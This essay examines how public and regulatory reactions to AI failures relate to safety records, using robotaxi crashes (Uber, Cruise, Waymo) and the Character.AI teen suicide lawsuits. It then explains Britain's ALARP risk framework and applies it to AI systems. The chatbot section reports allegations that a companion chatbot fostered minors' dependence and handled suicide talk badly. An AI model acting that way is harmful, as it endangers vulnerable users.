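Passengers can't learn from their own trips how often robotaxis have serious crashes, so most of what people know about AI failures comes from news of individual cases. One widely reported crash can change what people and regulators accept more than millions of uneventful miles do. This is partly reasonable, because a crash can reveal things that a failure rate leaves out.

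### Why one death can matter more than a rate

In *Perception of risk*, Slovic discussed an accident's *signal value*, or what it suggests about future accidents. A train wreck can kill many people without much wider effect because people feel they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to the whole industry because people took it as a warning of worse accidents.

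A failure can change people's estimate of how often a system fails. Suppose a new self-driving fleet has driven 3 million miles, and people think there is a 90% chance that it is about as safe as human drivers, with one death per 100 million miles, and a 10% chance that it is ten times as dangerous. If the fleet then kills someone, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 10% to 49%, because the probability of a death this early is about 3% if the fleet is safe and 26% if it is dangerous. One more death caused by a human driver would change almost nobody's estimate of how dangerous human drivers are, since about 100 people die on American roads every day.

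People can also learn from a failure whether a company controls its system and tells the truth about it. If outsiders find that a company hid half of the crashes they could check, its true failure rate may be twice the rate it reports.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how signals about a risk spread. Journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on news of an event, and each decides what to emphasise, leave out or add. People then respond to the version that reaches them. Their responses, such as lawsuits, lost sales and new rules, can affect other companies and even other technologies. The process can also make a risk seem smaller. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* notes that any robotaxi crash is big news, while police receive reports of more than 15,000 crashes involving human drivers every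 day.

A headline can name a robotaxi even when another car hit the victim. The title of ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) names only Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo says another car hit the pedestrian and then swerved into the robotaxi. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in Dallas two weeks later, police said a car hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

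The idea of amplification describes reactions better than it predicts them. Almost any outcome fits it afterwards, since a strong reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as the reverse. Someone who learns from a crash that a company has been hiding failures also has good reason to react to more than the injuries. Calling that reaction amplification suggests that the risk has a correct size, usually the expected number of deaths, and that any larger reaction is an error.

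### Four failures compared

The table compares three robotaxi cases and one involving a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or partner.

| | Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Waymo, freeways, 2026 | Character.AI, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Pedestrian killed | Pedestrian seriously injured | No reported injuries | Deaths of teenagers, which families blamed on the chatbot |
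| Blame | Distracted operator and weak safety practices at Uber | A human driver for the first impact, Cruise's software for what followed | Waymo's software | Disputed |
| Disclosure | Police released video within days | Cruise left out a crucial fact | Waymo filed recall reports | Families published chats in lawsuits |
| Official response | Arizona suspended Uber's testing after 8 days | California suspended driverless permits after 22 days | California banned Waymo from freeways | State investigations and lawsuits |
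| Lasting effect | Uber left Arizona and later sold the unit | General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis | City service continues | Company barred minors from open-ended chat and later went bankrupt |

These cases can show that certain reactions are possible, such as a regulator restricting a service that has injured nobody, but not what failure rate triggers a reaction. They are famous because people reacted strongly, so they are poor evidence about the many failures that people ignored. They also differ in many ways. Uber, for instance, was testing a car with an employee behind the wheel, while Cruise was running cars with nobody in them to take over. With only four cases, it is easy to find several explanations that fit them all.

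### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classed her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path until it was too late.

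When the software did recognise the emergency, it held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless hard stops. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while the computer was driving. The company relied on the operator to step in, but she was watching a television show on her phone.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators, and Arizona for its lack of oversight. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

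The crash had a high signal value because the investigation found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. People do this everywhere, so the flaw put many others in danger, even though it had killed only one person.

After one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The effect on the rest of the industry was smaller. Toyota and Nvidia paused their tests, but Arizona suspended only Uber, and Waymo opened a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs in December 2018.

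### Did concealment cost Cruise more than the crash?

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her. It stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars. The DMV later said that Cruise had neither shown nor mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play it over a poor connection, and had relied on it to show the dragging instead of pointing it out. The lawyers blamed bad judgment and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did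 not find that staff had intended to deceive.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after learning from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. The suspension covered both deployment and testing without a human operator, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Within weeks, Cruise halted all its driving, recalled 950 cars and lost its chief executive.

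Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the crash and lost them once its omission came out. The DMV learned of the omission at the same time as it learned that Cruise's car had dragged an injured woman along the road, so the timing doesn't show whether concealment was decisive. Cruise might have lost its permits over the dragging even if staff had described it on the first day. The DMV's stated reasons included both misrepresentation and a danger to the public.

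An earlier Cruise crash drew a milder response. In August 2023, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the car's passenger was hurt. Nobody accused Cruise of hiding anything, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation. After the October crash, the DMV took the whole driverless fleet off the road. Concealment may explain some of the difference, but the October injuries were also much worse.

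Cruise's fines were all for concealment, through what it had said or left out. It paid $112,500 to a state regulator, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. The total of about $2.1 million was tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxis. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

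Concealment did Cruise some harm that the crash alone would not have done, and it probably made the suspension harsher or longer. It is impossible to tell from this case whether concealment did more harm than the crash. A company can also lose its programme without a comparable accusation of misleading regulators, as Uber did.

### Waymo's recalls and freeway ban

Waymo has had many more failures than Uber or Cruise, partly because it drives so much more. In late 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 cases, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars that December. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, although Waymo said that the car had braked from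 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

The size of the reaction did not always match the harm. In October 2025, a Waymo driverless car killed KitKat, a shop cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for letting voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars.

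The freeway failures had more serious consequences for the company. Waymo paused freeway trips and recalled nearly its whole fleet after more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It later resumed the trips. Meanwhile, in August, another state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger service area (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

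Another incident followed on 5 November, when three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. A video of this spread widely. On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in other states too.

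Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but its only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways. A second recall covers cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already fixed.

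The news reports give no freeway mileage, so we can't work out a failure rate from the 11 incidents. A low rate might not have changed the DMV's decision, because its complaint was that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after earlier corrective measures. That suggests the company couldn't reliably fix a known fault. A car entering a construction zone at freeway speed would also endanger workers who hadn't chosen to ride in it.

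Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, had warned in July against "overreactions caused by a single viral video", as quoted by Smart Cities Dive. The November ban came days after a viral video, and the publicity may have hastened it. But the DMV had a series of incidents to consider, and it restricted only the kind of driving in which they had happened, so Waymo's city service continued.

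### The robotaxi safety record

Unlike other companies, Waymo publishes the number of miles its cars drive without a human driver. This has allowed two useful comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers. One is by Waymo, and the other is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers.

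| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough that a person would typically tell the police |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

Both comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could noticeably affect the percentage. If the 58 is exact, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

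There are still too few miles to say much about deaths alone. At the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the same distance.

The crash rate for human drivers is the most debatable part of Waymo's comparison. Many people never report minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records and adds them back. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is sensible because some streets are more dangerous than others, but it makes the result depend on a model.

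The choice of method matters most in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures cover different types of crashes and different years, so both could be right. IIHS researchers also had the difficulty of judging from crash reports which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In Austin, where there was little data, they found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers.

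The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026), a podcast by the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, reports criticism that Waymo's statistics leave out pedestrians and cyclists and rely on outdated versions of its system. The claim about pedestrians and cyclists doesn't fit Waymo's current figures, which show 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The criticism about outdated versions is stronger, because the record combines years of driving by a system that keeps changing.

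Neither comparison covers freeways, so California's ban doesn't conflict with the 95% figure, which describes Waymo's cars on city streets. The record is good evidence that they are safer than human drivers there, but it doesn't show whether they are safe around freeway construction.

### Whether acceptance follows the record

In surveys by AAA, an American motoring organisation, the share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash. Most drivers were already afraid before the crash. News of it seems the best explanation for so quick a rise, though one pair of surveys can't prove it.

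The Cruise crash had no such effect. In AAA's survey of January 2023, 68% of drivers were afraid, up from 55% a year earlier, but that rise came nine months before the crash. A year later, after the crash and the suspension, the figure was 66%. By early 2025, it was 61%. (AAA changed the possible answers after 2019, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2017 and 2018.)

People have meanwhile kept riding in driverless cars. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, a period that includes Cruise's collapse. Waymo later reported more than 1 million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County alone, according to CBS News. Its total driverless mileage rose from just over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), to 271 million by June. It drove about as far in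 those three months as in the four years that IIHS studied.

Ridership is an imperfect measure of acceptance because it depends on how many cars Waymo has and where it may run them, and because a small share of the population can fill those cars. The 2026 Pew survey found that only 5% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, describes a public that may be growing more open to the cars but is often unwilling to give up control of the driving.

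Exposure to robotaxis fits the polls on trust better than news coverage or crash statistics do. People who have ridden in robotaxis or shared the road with them trust them more, though self-selection probably explains part of that. News seems able to raise fear quickly, but not every notorious crash does so. There is little sign that public opinion follows crash statistics directly, though a good record may help indirectly by keeping a company in business long enough for people to get used to its cars.

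Regulators' reactions have matched the safety record more closely than the public's, but regulators have given particular failures more weight than average performance. California allowed Waymo to expand in August 2026 and banned it from freeways that November. These decisions are consistent if officials were judging whether the cars could handle each kind of driving, rather than whether they drove better than humans overall.

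### Companion chatbots and minors

Nobody publishes a failure rate for companion chatbots, so the reaction to them has depended almost entirely on individual cases. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, arguing that it had released a dangerous product to children without adequate safeguards. Other families also sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had died by suicide.

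Deaths among users can't by themselves show how often a chatbot causes harm. About 10 in 100,000 older American teenagers die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had a million such users, about 100 would be expected to die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on them, and more if it attracted unusually lonely or unhappy teenagers. Chat records are better evidence of failure because they can show that a chatbot encouraged a child's dependence or responded badly to talk of suicide, whether or not it caused the death.

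Character.AI made its changes in steps. When Garcia sued, the company announced that mentions of self-harm would bring up a link to a suicide helpline. Two months later, it introduced a more restricted model for teenagers. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. That October, the company said it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats, and did so in November. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

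The company stopped these chats with minors 21 months after Setzer's death, whereas Arizona suspended Uber's testing 8 days after the crash. One likely reason is that the chatbot needed no permit that a regulator could suspend. Another is that a crash happens in public and the cause of death is obvious, while these conversations were private. Garcia learned how her son had used the chatbot largely from records she found after he died.

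The lawsuits didn't put most teenagers off AI companions. In a Common Sense Media survey in spring 2025, several months after Garcia's suit made national news, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried one and about half used one regularly. Many may not have heard of the case or may have thought it had nothing to do with them.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits came first but may not have caused it, since a chatbot company can also fail because too few users pay or because larger rivals offer something similar. In December, a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says that the service will keep running and that the accounts and data of under-18s won't be transferred. Adults will therefore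 still be able to use it, although nobody has established how often it harms them.

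## Setting limits with ALARP and related criteria

California restricted Cruise and Waymo only after their cars had failed. A regulator can also decide in advance how much risk it will allow and how much a company must spend on reducing it. British regulators do this with a tolerability framework that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed for nuclear power and later extended to other industries. Its central rule is that a company must keep each risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

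British health and safety law covers the risks that employers create for workers and the public, including those caused by software, even though the framework was not designed for AI. The EU AI Act words its duties differently.

### Three regions of risk

In his report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk for workers and the public. The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which treats the final judgement as one for the people who bear the risk, and not for experts alone. In 2001, HSE published a version for every industry it regulates. It has three regions:

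| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between the other two regions | Allows the activity if the risk is ALARP and the company keeps it under review |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually asks for nothing more, though the company must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

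The limit for workers matches the risk of death in the most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining. HSE made the limit for the public ten times stricter because the public has the risk imposed on it. That limit was also close to the risk of dying on British roads at the time, when traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year, or about 1 in 11,000. One in a million is roughly the yearly chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. It is far lower than the yearly chance of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 over a lifetime.

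HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite" because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. Even in construction, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

The roads have also become much safer since HSE chose its limit for the public. Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026) gives 1,556 deaths for the year, or about 23 per million people. A robotaxi fleet in a city of 1 million could kill almost 100 bystanders a year without exceeding the limit of 1 in 10,000, if the risk were evenly spread. That is more than four times the number all traffic would kill there at the national rate. No city would accept that, so the upper limit would rarely decide whether an AI system is safe enough. Most decisions would depend on what is reasonably practicable.

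To apply these limits to an AI system, a regulator has to convert them into failure rates. Suppose a clinic's chatbot answers 100 medical questions a year for each patient, and one wrong answer in 10,000 is fatal. A patient's yearly risk of death from the chatbot is then 1 in 10,000 if 1% of its answers are wrong, and 1 in a million if 0.01% are wrong, so the tolerable region covers failure rates from 0.01% to 1%. If one wrong answer in 1,000 were fatal, both failure rates would have to be ten times lower.

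### Societal concerns

HSE may act on a hazard even when the individual risk is low, because it also considers *societal concerns*, meaning the wider public reaction to a hazard, such as a loss of trust in the people responsible for controlling it. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

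Concerns about who is exposed can even lead to a ban. British law forbids employers to use workers under 18 in certain jobs with high exposure to lead, such as making lead-acid batteries. HSE calls this one of very few outright bans that rest on societal concerns, and public consultation confirmed that people wanted to keep it. A regulator could use the same reasoning to keep minors off companion chatbots while allowing adults to use them, without first establishing how often the chatbots do harm. (HSE has a separate limit for accidents that could kill 50 or more people at once.)

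### Gross disproportion

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The mine owner may leave out a precaution only by proving a "gross disproportion" between the two, so a sacrifice slightly greater than the benefit does not justify leaving it out.

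For a measure that prevents deaths, we can write the test as a formula. A company must adopt the measure unless:

cost > disproportion factor × deaths prevented × value of preventing a fatality

The *value of preventing a fatality* is the amount that people will pay for a small reduction in risk, scaled up to one death. In 2001, HSE used about £1 million, a figure it took from road safety. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, not that a particular person's life is worth £1 million. Together, 100,000 such people would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death.

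British values have since risen to somewhat more than £2 million. The rail industry recalculates its figure every year, and RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* records a new one in 2025–26. In its 2001 guidance, HSE doubled the value for deaths from cancer because it believed that people would pay more to avoid them, which is one way to include dread in the calculation as a number.

The disproportion factor has no fixed value. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for Britain's rail regulator and its main rail infrastructure company, notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it. HSE's rule of thumb is 2 where the risk to the public is low and 10 where it is high. Across industries, the review found a factor of 3 on some British railways, 10 for high nuclear risks, and a scale from 1 to 100 at one energy company.

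Under HSE's rules on costs, an AI company couldn't refuse a safety measure because it was short of money, so a start-up would have to meet the same test as Alphabet. Companies would also have to subtract any direct savings from the cost of a measure. If better sensors cost £5 million a year but save £2 million in repairs, only £3 million would count.

Most companies never do this calculation. HSE expects them to follow established good practice, such as fitting a guard to a machine however briefly anyone uses it, and assumes that the practice already strikes the right balance between cost and risk. A company needs a calculation mainly when good practice is missing or inadequate, as it often will be for a new AI system. The choice of factor therefore matters more for AI than for ordinary machinery.

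### A £6 million safety measure for robotaxis

Suppose robotaxis kill two bystanders a year in a city of 1 million people. The average resident's risk is 2 in a million, just inside the tolerable region. A new safety measure would prevent one of the two deaths and cost £6 million a year. If the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million, the result depends on the factor:

| Disproportion factor | Most the company must spend to prevent one death a year | £6 million measure |
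|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 million | May refuse |
| 2 | £4 million | May refuse |
| 3 | £6 million | Must adopt, but only just |
| 10 | £20 million | Must adopt |

The measure costs £6 per resident and reduces each resident's yearly chance of death by 1 in a million, which the average resident values at £2. People can agree on these figures and still disagree about the measure. Crash data cannot settle that disagreement, because the factor is a value judgement about how much more a company should spend on protection than the protection is worth to the people it protects.

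The average risk is low, so HSE's rule of thumb points to a factor near 2, which would mean refusing the measure. But HSE looks at the people most exposed. A street cleaner who works among the cars every night might face 20 times the average risk, or 1 in 25,000 a year. A regulator who considered the cleaner's risk could reasonably choose a higher factor, and a factor of 3 or more would reverse the decision.

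The value of preventing a fatality also involves judgement. Arup describes an Irish railway that multiplies this value by 3 when the railway has the main duty of care, by 1 when it shares that duty with the victim, and by 0.5 when the victim was acting illegally. So preventing a passenger's death could be worth six times as much as preventing the death of someone crossing the line illegally. If a robotaxi company copied this scheme, pedestrians who broke a traffic law would get much less protection than passengers, even though pedestrians gain much less from the cars.

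The answer can also depend on whether the company considers its risks separately or together. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement found in *Interpreting ALARP* that it is common in several industries to argue that a whole system is ALARP because each of its hazards is, which doesn't follow. Suppose a software-testing tool costs £5 million a year and prevents 0.2 deaths a year from each of five faults. With a value of £2 million per death prevented and a factor of 3, the company has to spend no more than £1.2 million a year on any one fault, so it could reject the tool if it considered each fault separately. Together, the five reductions prevent one death a year and justify spending £6 million, so the company must buy the tool.

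Fixing one hazard can also make another worse. Menon and colleagues note that on a submarine, a precaution against fire may increase the risk of drowning. A robotaxi that brakes for shadows would hit fewer pedestrians but cause more rear-end collisions. Testing the brakes and the pedestrian detector separately could miss this tradeoff.

### Should the disproportion be gross?

A factor well above 1 is controversial even in Britain. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argues that ALARP has sometimes become a "ratchet" that requires ever lower risks for negligible benefit. One of its examples is a radiation target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near nuclear sites. The nuclear regulator derived this target from the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million, assuming that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to the chance of a fatal cancer. The average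 person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

The regulator is meant to stop asking questions once a company meets the target, but the company must still go below it if it reasonably can. The taskforce also blames a culture of risk aversion among companies and regulators, which a lower factor wouldn't necessarily change.

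The taskforce proposed replacing "grossly disproportionate" with a test of what is proportionate, according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. The law firm also quotes a later judgment in a case between Baker and Quantum, where the court called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* reports that in late 2025 the government accepted all the taskforce's recommendations in principle and promised to implement them within two years. The Prime Minister also pledged to extend the approach to other infrastructure, according to Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025). If the change were applied to health and safety law in general, AI companies could find it easier to refuse expensive safety measures.

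The best argument for a low factor is that money spent in one place can't save lives in another. If safer road crossings prevent a death for every £2 million, the £6 million needed to prevent one death with the robotaxi measure could prevent three at crossings. But a robotaxi company that refuses the measure will normally keep the money or reduce its fares rather than spend it on crossings.

A factor above 1 also makes sense when the company does the calculation itself. It has an incentive to overestimate the cost and underestimate the risk, and the people it endangers may get little of the benefit. A factor of 2 or 3 leaves some room for biased estimates. A factor of 10 is harder to justify this way for a well-understood risk, though it may be reasonable if the risk estimate could easily be ten times too low.

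### Can software replace a weld inspector?

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, applied the principle to a program that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Some of them work for HSE. They compared three ways of checking a weld:

- An inspector examines every image, and is assumed never to make a mistake.
- The program examines every image and decides which repairs to order.
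- In a hybrid system, the program examines every image, but an inspector checks those that it labels with one of the two most serious defects, cracking or lack of penetration (a weld that doesn't go deep enough).

The method is to estimate how often the program makes each kind of mistake, multiply by the cost of that mistake, and choose the option with the lowest expected cost. An inspection costs £350. Repairs range from £500 for porosity (small gas holes) to £3,000 for lack of penetration. If nobody repairs a weld that lacks penetration, the expected loss is nearly £100,000, based on a 75% chance of a minor failure such as a leak and a 25% chance of a major one such as a rupture. Di Francesco and colleagues put the loss at half that for a crack and a tenth of it for porosity.

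The program labelled 94% of 246 test images correctly. It labelled nine of the 169 defective welds as sound, including two with cracks. It recognised all 60 welds that lacked penetration, but 60 successes don't prove that it will never miss one. The statistical method starts with every label equally likely, so it still gives about a 1 in 64 chance of a miss. At nearly £100,000 per miss, that chance alone adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each such weld.

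| True state of the weld | Inspector | Program | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds because it avoids most inspections and catches some false alarms, while the inspector is cheapest for every kind of defect. The best choice depends on how common defects are, so the same program, with the same failure rate, could suit a careful builder but not a careless one. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the hybrid has the lowest expected cost when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

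Di Francesco and colleagues also calculated the value of further testing. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, perfect knowledge of the program's reliability would be worth up to £5,107, because it might change which option is best. For sound welds, it would be worth nothing, because the hybrid would remain the best choice. They say the program's risk is ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth.

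That is an ordinary cost-benefit test, with a factor of 1, and is much weaker than the rule in *Edwards*. If losses from failed welds counted double, the hybrid would be the better choice only if at least about 92% of welds were sound. With a factor of 10, the threshold would be about 98%. The assumed losses also allow for few deaths, since a major failure costs £240,000 on average, about an eighth of the value of preventing one fatality in the robotaxi example.

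The assumption of a perfect inspector, by contrast, works against the program, since real inspectors get tired and miss things. Di Francesco and colleagues chose it to give the program the hardest possible comparison, but their method would work equally well with a realistic human error rate. The calculation is most useful for exposing such assumptions, so that someone who disagrees with the result can point to a particular number and change it.

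### Adding a fixed limit

A risk can be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still be too high. Suppose the best available program for recognising traffic signs misreads one stop sign in 200, and no affordable change would lower that rate. The program passes the ALARP test, but a car that relied on it would regularly drive through junctions without stopping.

One proposal for safety-critical AI combines ALARP with a numerical target, and requires developers to argue separately that a system meets each. For example, a driverless forklift may have to recognise when a worker is waving it through. The developer first sets a maximum rate at which the forklift may detect a signal that nobody gave, perhaps based on how often a human driver makes that mistake. The developer then has to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the forklift meets this target in tests on fresh data. Separately,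 the developer has to keep improving the training data and the model for as long as the improvements are worth their cost.

The target keeps an unsafe product off the market even if its developer has done everything affordable, while ALARP requires developers to make cheap improvements even when a product already meets the target. ALARP also becomes stricter as technology improves. If the price of the robotaxi measure fell from £6 million to £3 million, the company would have to adopt it even with a factor of 2.

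Somebody still has to choose the target, and HSE's limit for the public is one option. Railway engineers have developed two others. The French criterion, known as GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the comparable existing one. A German criterion, *minimum endogenous mortality*, limits the risk from a new technology to a small fraction, usually one-twentieth, of the natural death rate in the age group least likely to die. In Britain in 1999, about 130 in a million children aged 5 to 14 died, so one-twentieth would be 6.5 in a million per year.

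| Criterion | Most bystander deaths a year in a city of 1 million | A fleet that kills two |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for the public | 100 | Passes easily |
| One-twentieth of children's death rate | 6 or 7 | Passes |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 | Fails, so the risk must be ALARP |
| At least as good as the existing system | As many as human drivers would kill on the same trips | Depends on the drivers |

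The French criterion is the easiest to explain, but it can't be applied directly to the many AI systems that do jobs no earlier machine has done. Comparing these systems with people instead brings back the problems of the human benchmark, such as whether to use an average driver or a careful one. The criterion also allows a new system to be as dangerous as a very bad old one. The mortality criterion avoids this but ignores benefits. It would set the same limit for robotaxis and advertising drones, even if only the robotaxis saved lives.

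### Applying the test to AI

The formula requires an estimate of the deaths a measure would prevent, but many AI systems have no useful accident record to base one on. When likelihood is very uncertain, HSE assumes the harmful event will happen and concentrates on how bad it would be. This is sensible for a system that might kill people, but a regulator who did this for every imaginable failure would approve very little.

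A rough estimate is often enough. With the prevention of a death valued at £2 million and a disproportion factor of 10, the £6 million robotaxi measure is justified if it prevents at least 0.3 deaths a year, or three in ten years. The regulator doesn't have to know whether the true figure is 0.5 or 2, because the decision is the same. If the plausible range runs from 0.01 to 2, the company needs better evidence, and the calculation for the weld program shows how to work out what that evidence is worth. Menon and colleagues point out, though, that more confidence in an estimate doesn't make the system safer.

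If an AI system is updated frequently, its assessment may describe a version that is no longer in use. Di Francesco and colleagues note that retraining a model, or a change in its operating conditions, can alter which option is best. ALARP already requires periodic review, so a regulator could require a new assessment after every major update and whenever monitoring finds a change in performance.

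The update process can also be tested. Suppose an update would prevent one death a year but has a 1 in 20 chance of introducing a fault that kills two people before the company fixes it. The expected toll from the fault is 0.1 deaths, so the update is worth releasing. If a one-month trial on a tenth of the fleet reliably revealed the fault, it would reduce that toll to 0.01, preventing 0.09 deaths. Delaying the update for the rest of the fleet would lead to about 0.075 additional deaths. The trial is slightly better than an immediate release, but a two-month trial would be worse. Menon and colleagues similarly argue that a temporary increase in risk can be reasonable if it makes the system safer over its whole life.

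HSE's numerical limits apply only to deaths, but the formula can also be used for some other harms. In the earlier letting agency example, wrongful rejections cost applicants an average of $20 per application. If a human check prevented them all for $30 per application, the agency could refuse it under a factor of 1 but would have to adopt it under a factor of 2.

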